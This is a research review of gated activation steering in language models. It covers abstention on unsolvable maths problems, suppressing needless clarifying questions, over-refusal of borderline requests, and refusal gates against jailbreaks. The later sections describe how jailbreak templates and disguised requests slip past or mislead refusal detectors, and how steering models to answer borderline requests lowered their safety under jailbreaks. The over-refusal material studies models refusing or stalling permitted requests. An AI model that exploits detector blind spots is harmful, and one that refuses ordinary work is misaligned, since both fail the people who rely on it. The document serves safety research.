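The gates on PopQA make one decision per question. A gate that acts while a model works through a maths problem may make dozens or thousands of decisions, and each can change the text that the next one depends on. Without a gate, steering made two Qwen models give up on problems they could solve, and a gate of this kind prevented that. The gate in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) was meant to protect useful self-checks while the model was steered away from the rest, but it did no better than a gate that fired at random.

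### How errors build up

Eshraghi and colleagues use a simple equation to describe how an error at one token affects the tokens after it. Let s measure how far the current hidden state leans towards the wanted behaviour. Then, apart from random variation,

s(next) = φs + (1 − φ)b + γg

Here b is the level without steering, γ is the shift from one edit, and g is 1 if the gate fires and 0 otherwise. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from b that carries over to the next token. One edit shifts the next token by γ, the one after that by γφ, then by γφ², and so on, for a total of γ/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.9, the total effect of a false trigger is ten times its immediate effect. At that φ, a gate that fires wrongly on one token in ten shifts the average token by γ.

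Steering more often can also do more harm than good. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared a single edit before the first arithmetic step with an edit before every arithmetic step. On 512 test problems, the repeated edits changed more outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

In reasoning models, steering edits may affect later tokens mostly through the words they change. Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered maths solutions through the model with and without the edits. For 99.1% of tokens, excluding those directly after an edit, the probabilities in the two runs were within 20% of each other, so an edit that didn't change a word had little lasting effect. Vitenko edited only at paragraph breaks, and edits at every token could behave differently.

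The loop can correct errors or amplify them, depending on what the gate detects. The gates that Eshraghi and colleagues built fire when the hidden state leans too little towards the wanted behaviour. The edit strengthens that lean, which makes the next firing less likely. If a gate instead fires when a problem looks unsolvable, and its edit pushes the model towards calling the problem unsolvable, each firing could make the next one more likely. One false trigger on a solvable problem could then lead to a series of them.

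### Admitting that a problem has no solution

The gate in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* is of this second kind. The paper uses ReliableMath, a benchmark of 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 variants that lack a necessary fact or contradict themselves. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters but also requires them to be the same, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

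Two logistic probes score the hidden state at each token. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicts whether the model's written solution treats it as unsolvable. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe predicted "solvable". Llama's hidden state seems to have represented the contradiction without this affecting the written solution. The edit adds the knowledge probe's direction, the verbalization probe's direction, or a combination of the two.

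Without a gate, strong steering along the verbalization or combined direction raised Qwen3 4B Instruct's abstention rate on 280 solvable problems from 1% to roughly 60–80%. Restricting the edit to tokens where the knowledge probe's output exceeds 0.5 brought abstention on solvable problems back down in both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B, while abstention on unsolvable problems still rose. The combined direction worked best in the 4B model, and the knowledge direction alone worked best in the 30B model.

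Judging by the paper's worked examples, the gate opens when a problem looks unsolvable, which also fits the results. The text is confusing on this point because it describes steering as limited to tokens where the model shows "latent solving capacity", which suggests solvable problems. But a logistic probe's output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its score is positive, and the paper labels positive scores as predictions of "unsolvable". The licence-plate problem scores +0.72, and a problem involving division by zero scores +2.55.

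That threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because 81% of the probe's training examples came from unsolvable problems. Unless training allowed for this imbalance, Elkan's correction converts an output of 0.5 to a 19% probability that the problem is unsolvable, assuming solvable and unsolvable problems are equally common. In ordinary use, where few problems are unsolvable, the probability would be much lower.

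Using the knowledge probe for the gate probably helped limit the feedback. In Qwen3 4B, adding a mention to the prompt that the problem might be unsolvable changed the verbalization probe's classification in 31% of cases and the knowledge probe's in 18%. The knowledge probe seems to depend less on what the model is inclined to write, so a false trigger that changes the text is less likely to keep the gate open.

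Steering moved the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B in the intended direction, but both models abstained about as often as before at every strength, with or without the gate. These failures came from the steering, not from cases the gate missed, because ungated steering failed too. Gemma's knowledge probe also performed about as well as those of the two Qwen models, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.79 and 0.82.

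The evidence that the gate worked in Qwen is incomplete because the paper, which presents the gated results as graphs, compares them with ungated steering but not with a random gate. Any gate that stays closed on some tokens weakens steering overall, whichever tokens it picks. Weaker steering might still be enough to make the model abstain on an unsolvable problem, where it may already be close to abstaining, but not on a solvable one.

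In the paper's prompting experiment, telling a model that the problem was very likely unsolvable raised abstention much more on unsolvable problems than on solvable ones. Pressure to abstain can therefore have a selective effect even when it is applied to every problem. Comparing the probe with a random gate that fires at the same rate would show whether the probe adds to this selectivity.

### Steering away needless doubt

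Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Let me verify" and check work that is already correct. Vitenko's method, VERS, steers Qwen3 1.7B away from such checks to shorten its reasoning. It uses two auxiliary models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that turns a description back into a hidden state. Vitenko took 35 points from a single solution, each just before the model expressed doubt. In each description, Vitenko replaced the part that predicted the next words with a prediction that the derivation would continue. The steering vector N is the average change this made to the rebuilt hidden states, scaled to length 1.

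During generation, VERS adds N at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α|h|N

With α at 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state. On GSM8K, adding it cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. An instruction to be concise cut tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss from steering was larger on harder problems. On MATH-500, which has competition-style problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy didn't change at the easiest level and fell by 8.2 points at the hardest.

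One possible reason is that hard problems need more of their checks. To find out which checks help, Vitenko stopped the model before and after 43,539 episodes of doubt and made it give its current answer each time:

| Answer before and after the doubt | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right, then still right | 41.4% |
| Wrong, then still wrong | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |

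Only the episodes in the first row count as useful here, and those in the second count as redundant. These labels are approximate because a check labeled redundant may prevent a later error, and a model that skips a useful check may still find the mistake another way.

Vitenko first tried to make the edit itself selective by building the vector only from redundant doubt. This vector was almost identical to one built from useful doubt (cosine similarity of at least 0.98), and applying it reduced accuracy about as much as applying N. This left open whether a gate could do better by choosing where to apply N.

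### The probe against random skipping

The gate's probe scores the hidden state at every paragraph break to predict whether a useful check is about to start. When the score is above a threshold, VERS skips the edit at that break and the next three. Because this probe switches steering off, its errors have the opposite effects from those of most gates. VERS applies an unwanted edit (a false trigger) when the probe fails to detect a useful check, and skips a wanted one (a miss) when the probe fires before a redundant check.

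The probe's AUROC was 0.84, but useful checks follow only about 0.5% of breaks. With the threshold set to fire at 10% of breaks, the probe caught 37% of the breaks that came directly before a useful check in unsteered solutions. This is well above the 10% expected by chance, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of useful checks exposed to steering. Only about one firing in 50 came directly before a useful check.

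To control for the effect of steering less, Vitenko ran a version that skipped random blocks of four breaks and left about the same share of breaks unsteered as the probe did (28.2% versus 27.8%). Both versions attempted 400 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, four times each.

| | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Random skipping | 87.75% | 29.5% |
| Probe gate | 86.75% | 20.1% |

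The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 2.7 points in favour of random skipping to 0.6 points in favour of the probe. On another 400 problems of the same levels, steering at every break had lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so a good gate could probably have helped by more than 0.6 points. The difference in tokens is clearer, with an interval from 6.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

Vitenko's explanation is that the probe tended to fire at the start of a long run of doubt. Once steering stopped, the whole run could continue, and most of it was redundant. Counts from 200 solutions for each version support this (the last column is derived):

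| Steering | Useful checks per solution | Redundant checks per solution | Useful checks per 100 redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| At every break | 0.12 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.6 | 6.3 |

The probe preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping did, but it also preserved 2.6 times as many redundant ones. The difference in the last column may be partly due to chance, since random skipping left only 48 useful checks in the whole sample.

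The gate kept four times as many useful checks as steering at every break, but the solutions were longer. Vitenko also compared the gate with random skipping, which kept twice as many useful checks as steering at every break simply because it steered less. The further checks the probe saved brought no measurable gain in accuracy over random skipping. Without this second comparison, the gate would have looked like a partial success.

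Most of the checks labelled useful were probably not essential, because steering at every break removed 84% of them but lowered accuracy on similar problems by only 3.3 points. For every three episodes of doubt that fixed an answer, about two ruined a correct one. A gate that lets long runs of doubt continue may therefore protect the harmful episodes as well as the helpful ones.

Vitenko trained the probe on unsteered solutions, but during generation it scored hidden states that followed earlier edits. It fired at 12.1% of breaks instead of the intended 10%. Eshraghi and colleagues avoid this kind of drift by calibrating each gate while steering is active, although this corrects only how often a gate fires, not whether it fires in the right places.

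The firing rates also suggest a feedback loop. If the firings had been independent, blocks of four would have left 1 − 0.879⁴, or about 40%, of breaks unsteered. The actual share was 28%, which means many of the blocks must have overlapped. This is probably because a pause in steering lets the model start doubting, and the doubt makes the probe fire again.

This clustering makes the control slightly imperfect. Random skipping matched the share of unsteered breaks and the length of each block, but its blocks were more evenly spread. Some of the probe's extra tokens may therefore come from long pauses in steering, regardless of where they began. Copying the probe's pattern of pauses into other solutions would separate the effect of length from the effect of location.

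### When a gate beats random firing

Repeated gating can work better than random gating. Eshraghi and colleagues compared gates with the same steering vector, strength and budget (the share of tokens a gate may steer). One of their gates picks the tokens that lean least towards the wanted behaviour, and the other also takes recent tokens into account. They tested both on two models, aiming to reduce toxicity, increase fear or increase sadness. At the smallest budgets, their gates changed the text two to three times as much as a random gate did.

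Their gates also did less damage than a random gate. When Gemma 2 2B followed ordinary instructions with half of its tokens steered away from toxicity, perplexity was 24.5 with the simpler of the two gates and 30.2 with the random gate, compared with 23.0 without steering. Ungated steering raised perplexity to 41.2. About two-thirds of the simpler gate's improvement over ungated steering came from steering half as many tokens, since the random gate achieved that much too. Without the random gate for comparison, the whole improvement would have been attributed to how the simpler gate selects tokens.

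These gates have an easier task than the one in VERS because they measure the property the edit changes, at the token where the edit applies. Vitenko's probe has to predict whether a line of thought the model hasn't begun will correct a mistake.

A gate can also beat random firing and still not be worth using. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a probe that detects when a user hasn't yet given enough information for a task. Their gate doesn't edit activations. When it fires, an added instruction makes the model ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user answers it. The random gate asks equally often in each conversation. These are the percentages of 423 conversations that ended with a correct result:

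| Model | No gate | Random gate | Probe gate | Gate with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76.4 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 30.0 | 58.4 | 66.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 | 86.1 |

The probe gate beat the random gate by 14 to 28 points, so the probe clearly helped the models ask at better moments. But compared with no gate, it clearly improved only Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen worse. Badly timed questions did so much harm that the random gate was easy to beat. In Qwen, even a gate that was always correct about whether information was missing did no better than never prompting the model to ask.

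## Stopping an agent from asking needless questions

The probe gate that Kamiński and colleagues tested made models ask users for missing information. Some models instead ask about things the request already makes clear. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small agents that reply "Which draft do you mean?" when only one draft fits. Their gate, which combines two probes, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's mistakes on clear requests by almost 90%, but the model guessed slightly more often when a request was ambiguous.

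### Pairs with the same wording

Each scenario gives the agent a one-line instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace of three items. The agent must either name an item to act on or ask one question. Scenarios come in pairs that share an instruction and differ only in their items. The instruction is clear in one workspace and ambiguous in the other, so a probe can't tell them apart by its wording.

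A fixed rule, used in place of a human supervisor, compares each reply with the correct answer. It counts a reply as a failure if the model asks a needless question or guesses when the request is ambiguous. When Zavattari and colleagues collected their training data, Qwen asked needless questions on 84% of clear requests and Gemma 2 2B on 90%.

Suppressing every question would also suppress the ones the agent needs to ask. In *Steering Large Language Models Toward Clarification through Sparse Autoencoders*, Petrova and Kovalev (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B to ask more often on a dataset with ambiguous instructions. Its rate of clarifying questions rose from 61% to 95%, and its task success rose from 6% to 21%.

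### A gate with two conditions

Both probes score the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The belief probe predicts whether the request is ambiguous, and the behaviour probe predicts whether the model is about to ask a question. The gate fires only if the request looks clear and a question looks imminent.

Both conditions can hold at once because the model's representation of ambiguity barely affects whether it asks a question. When Zavattari and colleagues changed Qwen's hidden state to represent the request as strongly unambiguous, at most 1 of 74 needless questions disappeared. The belief direction is therefore useful for detection but not for steering.

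The edit uses the behaviour probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, and sets the hidden state's component along it to a fixed value c:

h′ = h + (c − h · d)d

Suppose this component averages 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts. The milder edit sets it to 1, and the stronger edit subtracts a further 3, the gap between the averages, to reach −2. Either edit happens once, just before the model starts its reply. On 74 needless questions not used in training, the milder edit turned 20% into actions and the stronger edit turned 97%.

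There are four kinds of case, and the gate should fire on only one of them. The frequencies below are approximate averages for unsteered Qwen, calculated from the failure counts in the main test:

| Request | Model is about to | Gate should | Cases per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ask | Fire | 84 |
| Clear | Act | Stay closed | 16 |
| Ambiguous | Ask | Stay closed | 94 |
| Ambiguous | Act | Stay closed | 6 |

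A perfect behaviour probe on its own would fire 178 times and be right 84 times, a precision of 47%. If a belief probe that passes 95% of the clear requests and wrongly passes 3% of the ambiguous ones were added, the combined gate would fire on about 80 needless questions and 3 legitimate ones. Precision would rise to about 97%, while recall would fall from 100% to 95%. If the behaviour probe also had a recall of 95% and the two probes' errors were independent, the combined recall would be about 90%.

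False-trigger rates don't multiply in the same way. When the model is about to ask a legitimate question, the behaviour probe correctly fires, so only the belief probe can keep the gate closed. Both probes have to fire wrongly to open the gate only when neither condition holds, which is the rarest case in the table. The behaviour condition probably matters most outside these scenarios. For example, a maths problem may count as a clear request, but the model isn't about to ask a question, so it needs no edit.

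### Fewer questions and a few more guesses

Zavattari and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen with three seeds, each with newly trained probes and 200 new scenarios. Each entry gives the number without steering, then with gated steering.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 91 → 24 | 86 → 17 | 95 → 16 |
| Actions on ambiguous requests | 8 → 11 | 6 → 8 | 5 → 9 |
| Failures on clear requests (derived) | 83 → 13 | 80 → 9 | 90 → 7 |

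Across the three seeds, failures on clear requests fell by 89%, from 253 to 29. Qwen also asked 2 to 4 fewer legitimate questions per seed, out of about 93, because it guessed instead. It always chose the most probable next token in this experiment, so a reply could change only if the gate fired. The nine additional guesses therefore mean at least nine false triggers, or about 3% of the legitimate questions.

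In an earlier test, the stronger edit led Qwen to act on the correct item 95% of the time. If it worked equally well here, the gate's recall was about 93%. Gate misses would then account for about 17 of the 29 remaining failures on clear requests, and steering failures for the other 12.

Gated steering prevented about 25 needless questions on clear requests for each additional guess on an ambiguous one. Zavattari and colleagues count both errors equally but acknowledge that guessing is more serious. A needless question takes the user a moment to answer, while sending the wrong draft may be impossible to undo. On this test, where half the requests are ambiguous, the gate is worthwhile if a guess is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless question. If only one request in 20 were ambiguous, the same error rates would raise that threshold to about 470 times.

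They also simulated an overseer with limited attention, who watches fewer replies as trust in the agent grows. This overseer's interventions fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. The gate looks better by this count than by total failures, because the overseer misses any failure in an unwatched reply.

Adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, instead of steering, raised the overseer's interventions to 80, 66 and 82 on the three seeds. The instruction clearly didn't help. Whether it did harm is less certain, because the count rose by only one on the second seed and depends partly on which replies the overseer happens to watch. Another wording might have worked better.

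To check for side effects, Zavattari and colleagues ran a 12-item capability test with each seed. Scores didn't change, but the gate fired on 2 of the 36 items, a rate they describe as essentially never. Even if all 36 items were independent, that result would be consistent with an underlying false-trigger rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

### A better direction on Gemma

As a control, Zavattari and colleagues built a "question style" direction. They gave the model the same clear requests under two instructions, always ask or never ask, and took the difference between the average hidden states. The direction should represent the form of the reply and carry little information about whether a question is needed.

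The style direction had little effect on Qwen. On Gemma, the milder edit turned all 76 needless questions into actions when it used the style direction, but only 9 when it used the behaviour direction. Under the same gate, the style direction reduced the simulated overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the behaviour direction. The two directions overlap much more in Gemma (cosine similarity of about 0.5) than in Qwen (about 0.1).

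Zavattari and colleagues conclude that selectivity comes from the gate, while the best direction depends on the model. The 89% reduction in the overseer's workload on Gemma supports this indirectly. The edit came from an instruction never to ask, but a model that never asked would fail on every ambiguous request, which is half the test, and the workload would stay high. The edited model must still have asked most of the legitimate questions.

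### Testing whether the gate provides the selectivity

Zavattari and colleagues did not test ungated steering. They changed the direction but kept the same gate throughout, and they tested neither probe as a gate on its own. If the edit stopped legitimate questions as easily as needless ones, ungated steering on Qwen would result in about 300 failures over the three seeds, compared with 272 without steering and 57 with the gate. But if the edit is less likely to stop legitimate questions, some of the selectivity comes from the edit itself.

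Fine-tuning is the closest comparison that doesn't use a gate. Zavattari and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in the layers where steering worked, using corrected replies and examples of good behaviour. On Qwen, this reduced the overseer's workload more than gated steering did, and the model still asked most of the legitimate questions. On Gemma, the same training made the model act on all 100 ambiguous requests. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model selective without a gate, but it doesn't do so reliably.

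Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, removed the gate from a similar system that steers Qwen2.5-1.5B towards calling external tools. Their gate adds the steering vector when a probe is confident that the request needs a tool, subtracts it when the probe is confident that it doesn't, and otherwise does nothing. These counts are derived from the rates they report:

| Steering | Calls on 96 requests that need a tool | Calls on 96 requests that don't |
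|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 14 |
| Ungated | 35 | 48 |
| Gated | 34 | 5 |
| Gated, random direction | 10 | 8 |

The gate kept almost all the wanted calls and removed far more unwanted ones than steering had added. Part of that reduction comes from subtracting the vector, which an ordinary on-off gate wouldn't do. The random direction added no wanted calls, so the gate needs an effective edit. Most of the remaining missed calls are steering failures, since ungated steering missed almost as many.

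The most direct test of the claim uses a random gate. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, steered three models that answer questions about images. When a question could refer to several people or objects, the model should ask which one the user means or, in a second task, give an answer for each. Their gate also adds or subtracts the vector, depending on whether a probe classifies the question as ambiguous. The figures below are averages over the three models and two tasks, all with a prompt that asks for the wanted behaviour:

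| Steering | Appropriate responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6 |
| Added to every input | 59.0 |
| Random gate | 56.2 |
| Probe gate | 77.0 |
| Gate with true labels | 87.7 |

The random gate uses the same vectors and strengths as the probe gate but adds or subtracts with equal probability. The difference of about 21 points between them therefore comes from the probe's information about each question. Without the probe gate, models responded as if the question were ambiguous on 86.4% of ambiguous inputs and 66.3% of clear ones. With it, the rates were 73.6% and 17.0%, so the gate lost some of the wanted responses but prevented most of the unwanted ones.

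Riedler and colleagues also separated gate errors from steering failures. On the task that calls for a clarifying question, their probe was right 77% of the time, and wrong classifications accounted for 72% to 96% of the behavioural errors. On the other task, the probe was right 94% of the time, and most errors occurred despite a correct classification.

Some edits are partly selective even without a gate. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models along one direction, with no gate, to make them call tools more often. On factual questions, the extra searches by Qwen3 4B fell mostly on obscure subjects that the model couldn't answer from memory. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 56%, at about 1.1 searches per question. Steering too strongly removes this selectivity. At a strength of 2, four of the five models in the study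 called a tool on every question.

### Simple tasks and few suitable models

Real requests rarely come with three items and one correct choice, and ambiguity may be harder to detect with a belief probe in a long conversation. The rule-based overseer accepts any question about an ambiguous request, so it can't detect a drop in the quality of those questions. But its basic verdicts seem sound. An independent annotator judged 60 replies from before and after steering, without knowing which were which. Failures that needed intervention fell by 81% in the annotator's judgements, compared with 87% under the rule.

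Some needless questions can be prevented without steering. Early in Zavattari and colleagues' project, three models often asked a legitimate question, received the answer and then asked again, because the agent's second prompt left out its first question. The researchers retested two of the models with the question included, and the problem disappeared in both.

Only five of the 13 model families considered were suitable for the study. Training the behaviour probe requires some clear requests where the model asks a question and some where it acts. Three of the rejected models asked a question on all 100 clear requests in the screening test, so they provided no examples of acting, even though they might benefit most from steering. A style direction might still work for them, because an instruction can supply the missing contrast.

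The gated steering results cover only Qwen and Gemma, and the belief condition may work less well in other models. Phi-4 asked needless questions on only about a third of clear requests, and its hidden states were much closer to the ambiguous side when it asked than when it acted. A gate that requires the request to look clear would be more likely to miss these needless questions.

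## Borderline requests and unfamiliar inputs

Zavattari and colleagues gave their clear and ambiguous scenarios the same wording, so their probe couldn't use the wording to tell them apart. Few gates for harmful requests have been tested this way. The CAST and REACT experiments counted false triggers on short Alpaca instructions, most of which don't sound dangerous. A borderline request, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, sounds harmful but isn't. One gate that had never fired on easier prompts fired on a fifth of a harder set of borderline requests.

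### Wording, topic or harm

A probe trained on harmful and everyday requests can separate them by wording alone. Suppose one number in the hidden state measures how dangerous the words sound, and another measures how harmful the aim is. Harmful training requests average (2, 1) and everyday ones (0, 0). The probe uses the difference between these averages, (2, 1), as its weights, so a typical harmful request scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and a typical everyday one scores 0. The prop-knife question, at (2, 0), scores 4, which is above the halfway threshold of 2.5, so it triggers the gate.

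Adding borderline requests to the harmless training examples helps reduce false triggers. If half of the harmless examples are at (2, 0), the harmless average moves to (1, 0), and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages becomes (1, 1). Harmful requests now score 3, borderline ones 2 and everyday ones 0, so a threshold of 2.5 correctly classifies the prop-knife question as harmless.

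This works only if hidden states represent harm separately from wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this on Falcon-Mamba 7B, which passes information between tokens through a running internal state instead of attention. The harmful and harmless prompts used the same sentence templates, with actions of similar length. A classifier that used only surface features of the text had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.99.

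The probe was less accurate on new topics. Bosco and Srinivasan also trained it on seven of eight categories of XSTest prompts and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each category. The AUROC averaged 0.95 but fell to 0.78 on the discrimination category. If harmful and harmless scores form bell curves of equal width, a gate that triggers falsely on 5% of harmless requests catches about 75% of harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.95 and about 29% at 0.78.

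A related experiment measured recall on an unfamiliar category. At a false-trigger rate of 5%, a direction fitted in Falcon-Mamba on 4 to 64 labelled prompts caught 62.8% of harmful prompts. A direction fitted in Llama 3.1 8B with many more labels, then translated into Falcon-Mamba's hidden states, caught 74.2% but still missed about a quarter.

### From no false triggers to 21%

Bosco and Srinivasan then used such probes as gates for refusal steering. As in CAST, they ran the gate once per prompt. They chose not to run it on every token because text that follows a flagged prompt also scores as harmful, which would keep triggering the gate.

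They trained the probe to separate harmful prompts from XSTest's borderline ones, then measured refusals on borderline prompts from the same source. These are the percentages refused:

| Model | Unsteered | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 12 | 86 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 87 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 69 | 11 |

The gate also added no refusals on RWKV-6, another model without attention, or on Zamba2, which combines attention with a design like Falcon-Mamba's. It didn't weaken the defence on Falcon-Mamba either, where the share of successful attacks for one type of jailbreak fell from 98% to 5% both with and without the gate. By the measures used for CAST, this gate kept the full effect of steering without adding refusals.

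Bosco and Srinivasan call the borderline test weak because the probe was trained on similar prompts. The gate fired on none of the 100 prompts, but by the rule of three, its false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 3%. The gate also left Falcon-Mamba's existing refusals unchanged, so the model still refused 12% of these harmless requests.

A harder test used the hard subset of OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The Falcon-Mamba gate fired on 21% of these prompts, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. These percentages would fit 17 false triggers in a sample of 80 prompts, in which case the true false-trigger rate could be from about 14% to 31%. The steered model refused 94% of the prompts that triggered the gate, but it would have refused some of them without steering, so about two-thirds of the false triggers turned an answer into a refusal.

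Tsatsos's probes flagged an even larger share of harmless requests that sound harmful. The gate on Falcon-Mamba may have done better because its training included borderline prompts.

Borderline requests can cause most false triggers even if they are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of harmless traffic and trigger the gate 21% of the time, while other harmless requests trigger it 0.1% of the time. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, the gate fires on 210 of the 1,000 borderline ones and 99 of the rest. An operator who tested only ordinary requests would estimate a false-trigger rate of 0.1%, about a third of the true rate.

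### Steering or a canned refusal

When a detector flags a request, the operator could return a fixed refusal message instead of steering the model. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two methods using the same detector. Both stopped every attack in the test. The system refused 47.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with the fixed message and 46.3% with steering.

Steering could still be the better choice if its false triggers did less harm than a refusal, but in this experiment nearly all of them led to a refusal. A gentler edit might have preserved more answers, but at lower strengths the steering was too weak to stop the attacks. Steering is probably more useful for aims such as reducing toxicity, where a fixed message can't replace the model's answer.

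The false-trigger rate also does not measure whether the edit works. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version of CAST with the same detector on Falcon-Mamba, and it too left refusals of borderline prompts at 12%. On harmful prompts, though, its edit turned about 90% of the answers into repetitive, broken text, a steering failure that a test on harmless prompts could not have revealed.

### Harmless requests in a suspicious format

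A gate can also fire on a harmless question because it is written in a jailbreak template. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors only on plain prompts, the detectors for Llama, Mistral and Zamba2 fired on every harmless prompt in such a template, because they responded to the template rather than the request inside it.

Adding harmless prompts in templates to the training data usually stopped the gate from firing on such prompts. On Falcon-Mamba, the share that triggered the gate fell from 78% to 0%. Zamba2 has two places where the gate can read the hidden states, and the fix worked at only one. At the other, the detector still fired on all the harmless templated prompts, although the same gate had added no refusals on XSTest. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that Zamba2 has no usable trigger at that second place.

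The detector for Falcon-Mamba never fired on MMLU or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so steering couldn't change the scores. These results suggest that false triggers are rare on exam questions, but neither benchmark contains borderline requests or jailbreak templates. Misses can also depend on a request's format, since people who want harmful answers can disguise their requests to keep the gate closed.

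### Behaviour that ordinary benchmarks don't test

A gate that adds refusals can't correct a model's existing unnecessary refusals. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, instead steered four models towards answering borderline requests. Without steering, these models refused between 36% and 65% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

They distinguish three kinds of specificity, the extent to which an edit changes only what it should. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills such as maths. Control specificity covers closely related behaviour, here whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity covers whether that behaviour survives a change in the inputs, such as adding a jailbreak to the same harmful requests.

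None of the five methods tested has a gate, but in two of them the size of the edit depends on the input. ReFT-r1 learns its vector with a strength that varies with the hidden state. Partial orthogonalization removes a direction from the hidden state, so a state with little of that direction changes little. To make the edit itself selective, the method takes this direction from the difference between borderline and everyday requests and reduces its overlap with the direction for genuine refusals.

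The table shows results for partial orthogonalization. Each entry gives the percentages before and after steering, calculated from the changes Goyal and Daumé report. The last two columns show how often a safety classifier judged responses to harmful requests to be safe.

| Model | Borderline requests answered (OR-Bench) | MMLU | Safe, plain harmful requests | Safe, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
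| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

This edit did well in the other columns, but the last column shows that safety under jailbreaks fell on every model. It also fell with each of the other four methods, and across all of them the drop ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. Four of the methods had a version trained partly on harmful requests paired with refusals, but leaving these examples out made little consistent difference.

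Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause by plotting hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. In the plot, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also make it more willing to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak.

A gate for this edit would face the same difficulty. It would have to open on borderline requests and stay closed on disguised harmful ones, and a false trigger could make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. However, looking at only two directions out of thousands can miss a difference that a probe would find. The detector on Falcon-Mamba was trained on both harmful and harmless prompts in templates, and it could tell many of them apart.

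### When the wrong input looks like a target

The same pattern appeared in a second task that didn't involve jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied passage even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steering with a difference of averages had these effects (again calculated from the reported changes):

| Input | Wanted answer | Before | After |
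|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a contradicting passage | The passage's answer | 55% | 80% |
| Question alone | The original answer | 42% | 40% |
| Question with an irrelevant passage | The original answer | 25% | 4% |

One of the irrelevant passages names the winner of the 1996 college basketball championship, but the question is about 1994. A search tool could easily return a passage like this by accident.

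To be useful, a gate would have to detect whether the passage in a prompt answers the question. A gate that fired whenever the prompt contained a passage would never trigger falsely on questions without one, but steering does almost no harm to those anyway. It would also fire on every irrelevant passage, so it would prevent none of the loss from steering on them. The gate's test set would therefore have to include passages that don't answer the question.

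### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu and colleagues did compare gated with ungated steering, and they tested behaviours much further from the target. Their benchmark, SteeringSafety, has 18 datasets on subjects that include stereotypes, flattery, moral judgement and political views. They steered three main models to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias. To measure side effects, they used

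side effects = √((1/n) Σ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the change in the score on dataset i, and n is the number of datasets outside the target behaviour. If four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the result is 10, the same as if all four change by 10. An improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size, so a gate can lower this number partly by preventing accidental improvements.

The comparison covers three set-ups. The standard one rejects any edit that changes the model's next-token probabilities on Alpaca prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. The second drops this filter and takes the most effective edit. The gated set-up also drops the filter but applies the edit only when a CAST-style gate fires.

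Without the filter, steering had a larger effect on refusals and hallucinations, but side effects often more than doubled. For removing refusals, the gate preserved the larger effect and brought side effects back to about the level of the standard set-up, which uses gentler edits and no gate. With side effects roughly matched, a strong edit with a gate therefore removed refusals more effectively than a gentler edit without one.

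Gated steering was also usually the most effective set-up for reducing hallucinations, and it added only minor side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, one gated edit cut hallucinations by 54.5% on questions about self-contradictory passages.

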